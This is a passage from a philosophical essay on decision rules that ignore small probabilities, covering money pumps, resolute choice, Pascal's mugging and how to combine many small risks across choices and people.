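For an agent that ignores unlikely states, this works exactly. Let t be the original cutoff, P(s) the original probability of a state s, and P(n) the original probability of reaching a later choice n. At the start, the agent ignores s if

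P(s) < t

When it reaches n, the probability of any state that is still possible has risen to P(s) ÷ P(n). If the agent also divides its cutoff by P(n), it ignores s if

P(s) ÷ P(n) < t ÷ P(n)

Dividing both sides by the same number doesn't change which states pass the test, so the agent ignores the same states as before. The states it counts also keep the same relative weights. So when the agent reaches n, it still wants to do what it planned to do there, provided it counts at least one state there.

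In the worked example, the agent had a 2% chance of reaching E, so its cutoff rises to 1% ÷ 2% = 50%. It counts the 60% chance of winning $1 and ignores the 40% chance of losing $1 million, so it values E at $1 and plays it instead of swapping it for nothing. Because it can foresee this, it values its original ticket at $1 and turns down the dealer's offer. Nobody can pump it for money, but it saves only a cent and is just as exposed to ruin as the agent that paid the dealer. The patient with the positive test would also keep to the original plan, by ignoring a 10% chance of a heart defect.

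The problem is even worse when the agent reaches a situation that was originally less likely than its cutoff. If E had come up only 0.5% of the time, the new cutoff would be 1% ÷ 0.5% = 200%. Every state in which E came up was below the cutoff at the start, so the original plan ignored them all. The agent now ignores everything still uncertain, even a 99% chance of losing the $1 million.

If the agent broke ties using full expected utilities, it would sensibly swap E here. But it would then maximise expected utility in every situation that it had thought less likely than its cutoff, which probably includes meeting Pascal's mugger. The agent ignores every state in which the mugger turns up, both before and after the meeting, so once they meet it breaks the tie using full expected utilities and hands over the money.

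The repair also makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that had E from the beginning would use a cutoff of 1% and swap it, while an agent with the same prospects that reached E by a 2% chance would play it. The agent also needs a fixed starting point from which to measure how unlikely its situation is. If it resets that point every morning, it can end up abandoning plans it made the day before. If it measures from birth, almost any situation it is in was once extremely unlikely, so its cutoff will nearly always be above 100%.

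The agent also has to keep the same list of states throughout, and Barrington's complaint that choices then depend on how someone describes the world applies here too. Suppose the list also records whether an unrelated coin lands heads. The 1.2% chance that E comes up and wins splits into two chances of 0.6%, and the agent ignores both. When it makes its plan, it then gives no weight to anything that happens after E comes up.

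Rescaling doesn't work in general for agents that ignore unlikely outcomes rather than unlikely states. Suppose a plan has a 0.6% chance that E comes up and the agent wins $100, and a 0.6% chance that E doesn't come up and the agent wins $100. At the start, the total chance of winning is 1.2%, which is above the cutoff of 1%, so the agent counts the prize. Once E has come up, the chance of winning is 0.6% ÷ 2% = 30%, which is below the new cutoff of 50%, so the agent ignores a prize it counted when it made the plan.

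Instead of raising the later cutoff to match the earlier one, the agent could use the same formula to lower the earlier cutoff to match the later one. If it wants to use 1% when E comes up, it has to start with 1% × 2% = 0.02%. It would then count the 0.8% chance of ruin from the beginning, keep its right to swap and refuse to pay the dealer. This is a much better result, but the earlier cutoff has to be lower when the later choice is less likely, so a mugger could get any chance past the cutoff by dividing it into enough stages. For example, a one in a trillion chance of a prize can consist of six stages, each with a 1% chance of success. If the agent can still back out before the last stage, then after five successes it faces a 1% chance, which it counts. To agree with that later choice, it has to count the one in a trillion chance at the start.

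## Can planning ahead protect the agent from exploitation?

Instead of adjusting its cutoff, an agent could change how it plans. The hardest test is the money pump with the $1 ticket. In it, an agent with a 1% cutoff pays a dealer one cent to lose the right to give up the gamble E, which has a 40% chance of losing $1 million.

### Taking each choice as it comes

The agent pays only because it predicts, by backward induction, that it will swap E. A myopic agent, which treats each choice as if it were the last, instead assumes that if it refuses the dealer, it will keep the ticket and play E if E comes up. It values refusing at $1 and paying at $0.99, so it refuses. If E does come up, the agent then swaps it. The agent keeps its cent and avoids any risk of ruin, which is the best result available when nothing is ignored.

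This is a lucky accident, because an agent should take its own future choices into account. Kosonen reverses the pump to show what can go wrong. In the earlier choice between a sure $100 and a 40% chance of $1,000, the agent has only a 2% chance of receiving whichever it picks. This time it starts with the gamble. A dealer offers to replace the gamble with the $100 for a fee of $1, and the agent pays because it ignores its 0.8% chance of the $1,000. If the 2% chance comes up, the dealer offers to swap the $100 back for the gamble. The agent accepts because it now prefers the gamble, so it has paid $1 to end up with the prospect it started with.

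Backward induction prevents this, because an agent that knows it will swap back can see that the $1 buys nothing. Looking ahead protects the agent from the second dealer but exposes it to the first.

Myopic choice does worse in a case Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin. The cutoff is just below 1%. The first gamble has a 1% chance of winning $10 and otherwise loses one cent. If the agent wins, it may trade its $10 for a gamble with a 1% chance of $10,000 that otherwise loses $10. If it wins again, it may trade the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000, and so on. Each gamble looks better than the money the agent gives up for it, so the myopic agent accepts them all. The second, for example, is worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $10 = $90.10, compared with $10. With five gambles in the chain, the agent has a one in 10 billion chance of winning the final prize and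 otherwise loses money.

The agent usually loses only a cent. The problem is that it has accepted the kind of long shot its cutoff was meant to exclude. If someone had offered it the five gambles as a single prospect, it would have ignored the prize and refused.

Planning ahead stops the agent from accepting every gamble in the chain, but it makes the first choice depend on how many gambles there are. An agent using backward induction would accept the last gamble if it got that far. It would refuse the one before, because winning would lead it to stake its winnings on a prize that is still too unlikely to count. It would accept the one before that, knowing that it would stop if it won. Continuing back to the start, it would accept the first gamble if the total number of gambles is odd and refuse it if the total is even. Adding a hundredth gamble to a chain of 99 would therefore make it refuse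 the first gamble, although it would never get near the hundredth.

A defender of cutoffs might object that backward induction often requires an agent to trust its future rationality even after it has made an irrational choice. But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) points out that this worry doesn't apply when every choice that backward induction recommends would end the decision problem. The pump with the ticket meets this condition, because the agent has nothing left to decide after it pays the dealer or swaps E.

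### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and follows it, even if it would later prefer to do something else. In the ticket pump, it plans to refuse the dealer and play E, which it values at $1, so it keeps its cent. But if E comes up, it has to accept a 40% chance of losing $1 million, even though it could walk away without losing anything. Raising the cutoff in line with the probabilities led to the same choice.

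Kosonen thinks resolute choice is tolerable when only gains are involved. At worst, the agent keeps a sure $100 when it would rather gamble on $1,000. With losses, however, the agent could accept a 49% chance of arbitrarily bad ruin for almost no possible gain. She writes, "No reasonable theory recommends making this choice."

For this reason, resolute choice helps other people who violate Independence more than it helps an agent with a cutoff. Some people prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but go for the larger prize when both are made less likely. A resolute person with these preferences may have to take the even chance when they would rather have the sure million, but many sensible people would take that gamble anyway.

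A defender could reply that playing E should be judged as part of the best plan, which carried only a 0.8% chance of ruin when the agent adopted it. Gustafsson considers a similar argument, that it makes sense to follow a plan if what it now offers is still better than what the agent could have expected without it. Playing E fails even this condition, because E is worth about −$400,000, whereas without the plan the agent would have paid the dealer and expected $0.99. An agent that had paid would now have to play E too, with a cent less, but an agent that hasn't paid can still get out. Gustafsson's general objection is that a plan stops serving the agent's ends once the agent, all things considered, prefers to depart from it.

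Kosonen's point about committing in advance also answers this. Even an agent that rejects resolute choice would commit itself to playing E if it could, and that commitment is in effect what the dealer sells. So the plan was bad from the start, and the problem is not that the agent lacks the willpower to carry out a good one. Playing E does not become reasonable by being part of that plan.

It is also unclear how a resolute agent would get itself to play E. Gustafsson considers three ways. The agent might change its preferences so that it wants to play E, but if it must give up its preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against those preferences. It might bind itself in advance, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. But the original problem doesn't include this option, and if it costs more than a cent, the agent would rather pay the dealer. Or the agent might value sticking to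 its plans as an end in itself. It would have to value this at about $400,000 to play E, and Gustafsson thinks that merely having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it.

Edward McClennen, a philosopher known for defending resolute choice, doesn't think later selves must simply obey earlier ones. Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that McClennen wants the plan to be a reasonable compromise that benefits both the earlier and later selves. The obvious compromise here is to refuse the dealer and swap E, which saves the later self from a terrible gamble. But the cutoff makes the earlier self ignore the chance of ruin, so it values this plan at about $0.988 and would rather pay the dealer and have $0.99. The plan that both selves prefer to paying the dealer is to refuse him and play E, because it leaves each of them a cent better off.

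### Ruling out bad plans

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation for agents with cyclic preferences, and Kosonen adapts it to cases that involve chance. The agent should avoid, if possible, any choice that may lead it to follow a plan it would not pick if it could choose directly among all the plans. In the ticket pump, it would pick the plan of refusing the dealer and playing E. It departs from that plan if it pays the dealer, but also if it refuses, because it will later swap E. Self-regulation therefore gives it no guidance, since it can't avoid both choices.

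Kosonen then tries a narrower rule, under which the agent must not pay for a plan it could keep for free. This works well in the ticket pump, where the agent refuses the dealer and is free to swap E if it comes up.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, suggests a similar policy for agents that depart from expected utility in other ways, such as by disliking unknown probabilities. Jaffray's agent applies dominance to whole plans and refuses any step that belongs only to dominated ones. It would not pay the cent, because refusing to pay and playing E leaves it a cent better off whatever happens. But it could still swap E, because no other plan is sure to do at least as well.

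The rule against paying for what one could keep fails when the dealer makes two offers at once. Kosonen calls this the three-way pump. Suppose the agent again has a 0.8% chance of $1,000, made up of a 2% chance of receiving the 40% gamble. The dealer offers a 2% chance of $100 at two different prices:

| Choice | What the agent expects to end up with | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A 0.8% chance of $1,000 | $0 |
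| Pay 50 cents, and keep the right to swap the $100 for the gamble | A 0.8% chance of $1,000, less 50 cents | −$0.50 |
| Pay $1, with no right to swap | A 2% chance of $100, less $1 | $1 |

The agent pays $1. The rule doesn't forbid this, because the agent didn't start with a 2% chance of $100. But the agent could have had the same chance for 50 cents by taking the cheaper offer and not swapping.

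A stricter rule forbids paying more for a plan than the agent has to. It rules out both of the dealer's offers, so the agent keeps its 0.8% chance of $1,000. Kosonen objects that this is arbitrary. The rule stops the agent from choosing the $1 offer because a better plan exists, but allows it to choose something that it likes even less. (With nothing ignored, what it keeps is actually worth $8, so the rule happens to do it a favour.)

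Neither rule protects the agent from a dealer who changes the offer very slightly. In the ticket pump, suppose the dealer also reduces the chance of E by one in a billion. Paying is then no longer worse in every state than refusing and playing E, because there is a tiny chance that the dealer's change prevents E. Both of Kosonen's rules and Jaffray's rule therefore allow the agent to pay. The agent still pays a cent, although the reduction is worth only 0.4 × $1 million ÷ 1 billion, or 0.04 cents. This isn't strictly a money pump, but the dealer can get as close to one as he likes by making the reduction smaller.

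Jaffray shows that his own policy has a further weakness. Each step may belong to some undominated plan even though the steps together form a dominated one. He therefore thinks the agent's successive selves need to cooperate more closely, with later selves following recommendations from earlier ones.

### Planning with a moving cutoff

Foresight and commitment might better protect an agent whose cutoff changes. The agent in the earlier example lowers its cutoff from 2% to 0.1% when a jackpot ticket is available, so it switches from a sure $20 to a 1% chance of $5,000. If it knew that the dealer would then withdraw the jackpot ticket, it would refuse the first swap, because it would only end up paying to reverse that swap.

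The dealer can get around this by changing the order. Suppose the agent already has the 1% chance of $5,000, and the jackpot ticket is available today but not tomorrow. Tomorrow, the dealer will offer $20 for the gamble. The agent values the gamble at $50 today, but it knows that tomorrow it will consider the gamble worthless and accept the offer. So it pays the dealer $10 to cancel the offer, even though it could have kept the gamble for free by turning the offer down.

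A resolute agent would do that. This is much easier to defend than playing E, because a 1% chance of $5,000 is worth more on average than $20. But the result depends on when the agent plans. If it had planned a day earlier, before the jackpot ticket appeared, it would have committed to taking the $20.

The agent with different cutoffs at work and at home has the same problem. At work, it would pay up to $100 for insurance, but it doesn't buy a $60 policy because it knows it would sell it for $1 that evening. The insurer then offers an $80 policy that the agent can't resell. The agent buys it, paying $20 more than it needed to for the same cover, much as in the three-way pump. At breakfast, it would have paid a few dollars to stop the insurer from calling at the office. A resolute agent that plans at work buys the $60 policy and keeps it, while one that plans at breakfast never buys insurance.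 Commitment stops the losses, but it doesn't settle which cutoff the agent should use.

When the cutoff depends on the stakes, the agent also has to decide whether payoffs available only later count towards today's stakes. Suppose they don't, and the jackpot ticket will arrive tomorrow. Today's cutoff is 2%, so the agent plans to choose the $20 tomorrow. When the ticket arrives, the cutoff drops to 0.1% and the agent wants the gamble. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the agent knew all along that the ticket was coming.

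If later payoffs do count, the cutoff is 0.1% on both days and the agent keeps to its plan. But this works only when the large payoff is still to come. If the ticket is available today and gone tomorrow, the cutoff still rises overnight. Almost anyone also has some chance of a very large payoff later in life, so the cutoff would nearly always be at its lowest level and would hardly depend on the situation. If it had no lowest level, a mugger could lower it today by promising to make an enormous offer next year.

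The agent could instead keep its cutoff fixed by measuring the stakes once, at the start, and continuing to count payoffs it can no longer get. However, two agents with the same options could then choose differently just because one of them had once been offered a jackpot ticket. An agent that accepts this must reject Gustafsson's assumption that only what can still happen matters. Even then it gains little, because the dealer with the $1 ticket can exploit an agent whose cutoff stays the same.

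Foresight also gives only limited protection to an agent that regroups the possibilities for each pair of prospects. In the example with the random number from 1 to 100, a dealer charged such an agent 50 cents for each trade from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C. If the dealer leaves as soon as the agent refuses a trade, foresight limits the damage to one trade, as it did for the academic with the three professorships. Rabinowicz describes a more persistent dealer, who visits the agent three times and repeats any offer it has refused. On the last visit, the agent will accept whatever trade is offered. If it refuses once before then, it will end up with A after two trades, but if it accepts every time, it will end up with C after three. It prefers C to A, even with the extra fee, so it makes all three trades and loses $1.50.

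### What a money pump proves

All these cases assume that something is wrong with an agent that a dealer can exploit. One objection is that most people will never meet such a dealer. The textbook chapter *Risk* answers that the agent's preferences lead it to follow one plan when another would have given it a strictly better result, and that this, rather than the money, is the problem. Gustafsson adds that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck, including whom it meets. He doesn't claim that people with such preferences are likely to lose money.

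This is a good answer if money pumps are a test of preferences. The mistake in the ticket pump can happen without a dealer. A shipowner who leaves the lifeboats on shore to save a little fuel makes much the same mistake, because he gives up a means of escape from a disaster he ignores as too unlikely.

A second objection, which the agent raised in the ticket pump, is that the better plan was never available. Levi (2002), in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, argues that pumps spread over time don't prove what they are supposed to. As Rabinowicz reports the argument, an agent that can predict but not control its later choices never chooses an option worse than another one open to it. The agent does lose money, but Levi compares the loss to a tax on having certain preferences. Changing one's preferences to avoid the tax would be like the fox deciding that the grapes were sour. Gustafsson replies,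 as Kosonen does, that the preferences themselves are at fault.

Rabinowicz gives a different answer to Levi. Suppose the agent could settle the whole sequence of choices at the start but instead decides on each offer as it comes. The agent then loses money even though a better plan was available. Levi replied that ignoring an available option is itself irrational, so the fault lies in deciding one offer at a time, not in the preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because almost any option has more detailed versions that nobody stops to consider.

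According to Gustafsson, the philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that the argument can't rely on two different standards of rationality. In backward induction, we judge a choice by the prospects still open to the agent, but when we criticise the agent for paying the dealer, we judge the whole plan by the prospects open at the start. When E comes up, the agent should swap it by the first standard but play it by the second. Gustafsson sees no problem with using both, because they never conflict for people who maximise expected utility. If an agent's preferences force it to violate one of them, he thinks this is a reason to call the preferences irrational. But someone who accepts only one of the standards can still resist this conclusion.

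The economist Mark Machina argued that it can be rational to take account of what might have happened but didn't. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If the coin lands heads and Abigail wins, the mother wants to give Abigail the treat, not give it to Benjamin or toss again. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, so getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. On either view, the mother has a reason to respect the toss. It is hard to think of a similar reason for an agent to risk $1 million on E just because there was once a 98% chance that it wouldn't come up.

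In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak offers a more general defence of people who violate Independence. Two people may value money equally and agree about the probabilities, yet one may care more about securing a good minimum and the other about the chance of a large prize. Buchak thinks rationality allows either, and that defenders of expected utility have to explain why everyone should go only by the average. But this is not much help to an agent with a cutoff, because someone who cares about the minimum gives extra weight to the worst outcome, whereas this agent ignores it once it is unlikely enough. Buchak's theory also requires people to respect dominance, which many cutoff rules violate.

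Rabinowicz draws a more modest conclusion from money pumps. Because they work only on agents that make their decisions one at a time, they show which preferences are safe for such agents, not that any preferences are irrational in themselves. Nearly everyone decides this way, because planning a whole life in advance is difficult and self-control is limited. On this view, an agent could keep its cutoff and avoid the dealer by making all its decisions at the start. But in the ticket pump, it would plan to refuse the dealer and play E.

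## Should repeated small risks be judged one by one or together?

An agent that makes decisions one at a time usually applies its cutoff to each one separately, and the risks it ignores add up. Suppose a commuter saves a minute each morning by walking across a railway line instead of using the footbridge, and each crossing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Buffon would have treated that chance as zero, so a commuter who used his cutoff would ignore it every morning. But 250 working days a year for 40 years makes 10,000 crossings, and the chance of being killed on one of them is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

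In 2016 the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected that anyone who ignores small probabilities will accept an arbitrarily high risk for arbitrarily little reward, as long as the risk comes in small pieces. Suppose a sealed envelope holds a number from 1 to 10,000, and a stranger pays an agent a penny for each number it picks, on the condition that it dies if one of them is in the envelope. Nobody opens the envelope until the end, so each pick has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being the fatal one. An agent that ignores risks below 1 in 5,000 and judges the picks one by one will pick every number, which earns it $100 and guarantees its death.

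Isaacs was criticising Nicholas Smith, who replied the same year. Monton later gave much the same answer. As Kosonen explains it, an agent must evaluate relevantly similar choices together and may not ignore an outcome whose total probability across them is above the cutoff. The 10,000 bets add up to certain death, so the agent should count the risk in each one.

This works if the agent adds up all the bets on offer. If it adds up only the bets it expects to make, it can assume that it will refuse the other 9,999, so that its total risk is just 1 in 10,000, and take the penny. It can then reason the same way about the next penny. Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton assume rational agents can commit themselves to later choices. An agent that can do this could take one penny and stop, but an agent that can't needs some other reason to think it will refuse the later bets.

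### Which choices belong together?

Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one in a million chance of death, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. Suppose a driver ignores any risk below a cutoff of 1 in 100 million. The driver counts the risk of a 500-mile trip and decides to wear a seat belt. But the risk of driving one mile is only 1 in 500 million, so a driver who decides separately for each mile never wears one. A lower cutoff doesn't help, because the driver can always divide the trip into shorter stretches.

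If wearing a seat belt is a fixed nuisance per mile, someone who maximises expected utility gets the same answer whether they judge the miles one by one or together, because driving 500 miles multiplies both the nuisance and the danger by 500.

The essay proposes that the driver consider the lifetime odds of dying in a crash, which it estimates at about 1 in 100, and adopt a general policy of wearing a belt. It presents this as a way to carry out Monton's advice, since Monton declines to say what collective evaluation would look like. A reader's comment on the essay gives a more practical reason for the policy. An excuse for leaving the belt off today will probably apply equally to every later drive, so the driver should resist it now.

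The risks from a lifetime of driving form a natural group, but not the only one. People who consider dying in a car and dying on a bicycle equally bad have no obvious reason to judge the two risks separately.

If we keep widening the group, though, it soon includes almost every choice, since nearly all of them carry some chance of death. The total risk over a lifetime is far above any sensible cutoff, so an agent that grouped all those choices together could never ignore a risk of death, however remote. An agent that put each choice in its own group would again ignore each small risk, however many it took. Smith and Monton need "relevantly similar" to pick out something in between, and how the choices are grouped largely determines what the agent will ignore. A dealer could try to keep the risks separate by offering the agent a penny to cross a railway, then a penny to climb a ladder, then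 a penny to eat a wild mushroom.

### A budget for a lifetime

An agent could avoid the question of similarity by limiting the total risk it ignores. Suppose it will tolerate a 1% chance that some ignored disaster happens in the rest of its life, and it has n choices left, with independent risks. If it uses the same cutoff c for each choice, the chance of escaping every ignored disaster is at least (1 − c)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.99 gives

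c = 1 − 0.99^(1/n)

The cutoff rises as the agent runs out of choices:

| Choices left | Cutoff for each choice | A 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | counts |
| 101 | 0.00995% | counts |
| 100 | 0.01005% | ignored |
| 10 | 0.1% | ignored |
| 1 | 1% | ignored |

If the agent works out its cutoff once, at the start, it uses 0.001% throughout and the total stays within 1%. But suppose it starts again with a fresh 1% before every choice. The chance of escaping every ignored disaster over 1,000 choices could then be as low as

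0.99^(1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 0.99^7.49 ≈ 0.928

so the agent tolerates a total risk of about 7.2%. The last ten choices alone account for 2.9%. The agent is also dynamically inconsistent. At the start, it plans to pay to avoid a 0.01% risk that it knows will come up when it has ten choices left. When the time comes, it ignores the risk, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Having fewer dangers ahead doesn't make the present one smaller, so the agent can't justify relaxing by pointing out that few remain. If an old person has less to lose by dying than a young one, the utility assigned to the death should reflect that, not the cutoff.

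The obvious fix is for the agent to keep a running total of the risks it ignores and stop ignoring risks when the total reaches 1%. It can still accept risks after that, but it has to weigh them. This keeps the total from exceeding 1%, but it makes present choices depend on past ones. Suppose two agents each have ten choices left and face the same 0.01% risk. One has ignored no risks so far, and the other has ignored risks totalling 0.995%. The first can ignore the new risk, but the second has to weigh it because it is only about 0.005% below the limit. Strangely, the first agent's past caution would also let it ignore a 0.9% chance of death all at once.

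The ledger also doesn't determine what counts as one choice. Suppose an agent has 1,000 choices left and the formula gives it a cutoff of 0.001%. It is about to make a mountain drive with a 0.002% chance of death, which is above the cutoff, so it counts the risk. If it treats each of the drive's 500 miles as a separate choice, it has 1,499 choices left and its cutoff falls to 0.00067%. But the risk of each mile is only 0.000004%, so it ignores them all. The budget still caps the total risk the agent ignores, but whether it ignores a particular danger can depend on how it divides that danger into choices.

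### Chances too small to expect in a lifetime

Kaj Sotala's online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) ties the cutoff to the length of a life more simply. An agent may ignore a probability if it would expect fewer than one success from all the deals with that probability it could make in its lifetime. Sotala imagines someone who offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of keeping the promise. A person who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and would almost certainly never see one succeed.

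Sotala argues that maximizing expected utility makes sense for a single gamble because a policy of taking such gambles yields the average in the long run. This justification fails if a lifetime is too short for the average to appear. Kosonen agrees that the long-run argument doesn't cover every case. In her story, Satan repeatedly offers Pascal a vast reward on the toss of a biased coin, but everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of torment each time it lands tails. Pascal accepts every offer because each has a positive expected value, and the torment is almost certain to last until the Earth is uninhabitable. But defenders of expected utility can also argue from axioms such as Independence, and that argument doesn't rely on repetition. Sotala's point therefore removes only one of the two arguments for paying the mugger.

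The proposal would have people ignore far too much. The lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, well short of one expected death, so Sotala admits that his limit implies people shouldn't wear seat belts. He suggests lowering the limit from one expected success to a number such as 0.001, to suit the agent's attitude to risk, but says he is stuck on how to choose it. A reader's comment adds that any such limit makes decisions change abruptly. Under such a limit, someone who lives for 80 years should ignore a terrible event that happens every 80.01 years, but should devote their life to preventing it if it happens every 79.99 years and is bad enough.

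Sotala accepts that the cutoff depends on how long the agent expects to live, and thinks this makes some sense. A person in constant danger should concentrate on staying alive, while one with decades ahead might invest in a long shot such as cryonics, which freezes bodies in the hope of reviving them later. But the time an agent has left shrinks as it lives. In one of his examples, an agent has 1,000 units of time. Action A takes one unit, succeeds a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2. Action C takes five units, succeeds 1 time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. The agent has time for 200 attempts at C and expects two successes, so it doesn't ignore C's small chance of success. Always choosing C has a total expected utility of 4,000, compared with 2,000 for always choosing A.

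Now suppose the agent applies the same test to the time it has left. After 101 attempts at C, it has 495 units of time left, enough for 99 more attempts. It expects 0.99 successes, so it switches from C to A, which halves the expected utility of the rest of its life. It does this whether or not C has already succeeded. When it has time for only one more attempt at anything, it ignores any outcome that isn't certain. Applying the test to its whole life would keep the cutoff fixed, but an agent with one day left would then decide as if it still had a lifetime of gambles ahead.

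### One gamble or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets would win $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.5% chance of losing money overall, so both of his answers seem sensible. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma uses this exchange to test theories that depart from expected utility.

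Buchak's theory can explain them. It starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the agent squares that chance and values money in proportion to its amount, a single bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25, but the hundred together are worth about $4,005, and the agent would accept any series of three or more. But the colleague will meet many other small gambles. If he treats each one as part of that longer series and sticks to his plans, Thoma argues, he should stop refusing single bets and choose roughly as expected utility theory recommends. If he may frame each choice as narrowly as he likes, the theory gives him little guidance, because what it recommends depends on the framing.

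Thoma thinks this is a problem for alternatives to expected utility theory in general, and it applies to cutoffs too. With cutoffs, judging the risks together usually makes a danger look worse rather than better, as it does for the commuter, but it also brings the agent closer to expected utility theory. Suppose a delivery company's drivers make a million journeys, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. The company can expect about 100 accidents, and the number will almost certainly be between 60 and 140. If the company ignores the most extreme 1% of probability at each end, the average hardly changes. The cutoff then affects only events so rare that the company wouldn't expect even one in the whole series.

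That may be all a defender of cutoffs wants, since the agent would still refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. But it is hard to get the agent to take the long view and act on it. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, argues that a risk-averse person who tries to do so in effect faces a noncooperative game between successive "time-slices" of herself. The commuter is in a similar position, because this morning's self decides about only one crossing, and later selves will make their own decisions whatever it does.

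Another argument supports dropping the cutoff altogether in moral decisions. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to choose the highest expected value every time if the series is large enough. This is persuasive for risks like the drivers' accidents, but less so for Satan's coin, where even 20 million tosses leave the reward almost as unlikely as before.

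### Adding up across people

Judging risks together takes a lot of information, and Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that this creates a dilemma. People who apply a *de minimis* rule to risks one by one make the same mistake as the local officials who each ignored the chemical in food. If they have to combine the risks first, they lack the time and information to use the rule at all. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a cutoff.

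Under expected utility theory, the commuter can compare one saved minute with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death without listing all the other crossings, but that list matters if the commuter uses a cutoff. This difference weakens the defense that nobody can apply expected utility theory perfectly either. A better defense is that the commuter can use a rough lifetime budget, which only requires guessing how many risky choices lie ahead, not knowing what they are. This doesn't help when the risks fall on different people.

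A comment on Sotala's essay describes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. One ticket holder, picked at random, has to pay $20,000, and each of the others receives $1. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance would treat a ticket as a free dollar. The organiser collects $20,000, pays out $9,999 and keeps the difference. The scheme works even if each person plays only once, so adding up the risks in each player's own life wouldn't prevent it.

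In Kosonen's example of celebratory gunfire, someone shoots into the air above a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and the falling bullet has a 1 in 12,500 chance of hitting each of them. If each person ignores that chance, the shot looks like an improvement to all of them. But the shooter can see the whole crowd and add up the risks, which come to an 80% chance that the bullet hits somebody. Kosonen concludes that anyone who uses a cutoff should reject Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

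Her asteroid case is harder, because no single person makes the decision. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many crews can each fire at it with a tiny chance of success, but firing leaves a crew slightly worse off. If there are 50,000 crews, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of saving the Earth is 99.3% if they all fire. But a crew with a cutoff of 1 in 5,000 ignores the possibility that its own shot will make the difference, so it doesn't fire. If all the crews use this cutoff, none of them fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

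Kosonen suggests that the crews would have to ask whether they have a significant chance of making a difference together. They could all lower their cutoffs until the problem goes away. Alternatively, each crew could reason as if it faced all 50,000 choices itself, one after another, which extends Smith's and Monton's answer from one person to many. Considering their chances together needn't bring back Pascal's mugging. If a vast number of people meet the same mugger, they don't improve their chances by all paying him, since either he has magical powers or he hasn't.

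Deciding whose choices to include is as hard as deciding which of one's own choices are similar. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and one launcher that will probably miss. If each planet considers only its own chance, none of them fires, though at least one would probably have survived if they all had fired. If they consider their chances together, whether one planet should fire depends on how many launchers there are in distant galaxies, and with enough agents in the group, they might never ignore any outcome, however unlikely. An agent may also think there is a tiny chance that countless others face choices like its own. Either ignoring or counting that chance would then justify itself, because the agent would treat the group as small if it ignored the chance and as huge if it counted it.

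It is also unclear why the group's chances should matter to a crew that controls one launcher. A commenter on *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, objects that the collective probability isn't a feature of any option the agent has. The driver who buckles up can influence later drives by forming a habit, but a crew may have no influence over the other crews. Kosonen considers several answers. One is that groups can have reasons to act, and that their members then have reasons to do their part. Another comes from evidential decision theory, on which agents should choose the act that would be the best news. If the crews think alike, one crew's decision to fire is evidence that the rest are firing too, and so that the Earth will probably survive. But if the crews decide independently, firing is little evidence of what the others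 will do, and a crew that follows this theory with a cutoff of 1 in 5,000 will still not fire.

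## Does knowledge supply a safer cutoff than probability?

An asteroid crew that holds its fire does so because its chance of success is low. An agent could instead ignore an outcome because it *knows* the outcome won't happen. The philosopher Frank Hong defends this rule as an answer to the St Petersburg paradox, and Tomi Francis and Kosonen have examined it. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes an agent that first conditionalises on what it knows, treating it as certain and rescaling the other probabilities, and then maximises expected utility.

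The rule seems less arbitrary than a numerical cutoff. Fassio and Gao report in *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?* that people often defend it by saying that a rational person uses their knowledge to work out which option is best. A victim who knows that Pascal's mugger has no magic powers can ignore his promise, however large it is. This argument relies on the evidence being good enough for knowledge, whereas the evidence-based argument for rounding down relies on it being poor.

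The rule's implications are less clear when the chances are known exactly. Many philosophers deny that someone with a lottery ticket knows it will lose, however many tickets there are. If they are right, nobody knows that a fair coin won't land tails fifty times in a row, and the rule doesn't solve the St Petersburg paradox. Kosonen points out that the rule avoids fanaticism in every case only if people can know that a lottery ticket will lose. But then some probability, perhaps a vague or context-dependent one, must be high enough for knowledge, so the agent has a probability cutoff after all.

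### Paying to keep the worse ticket

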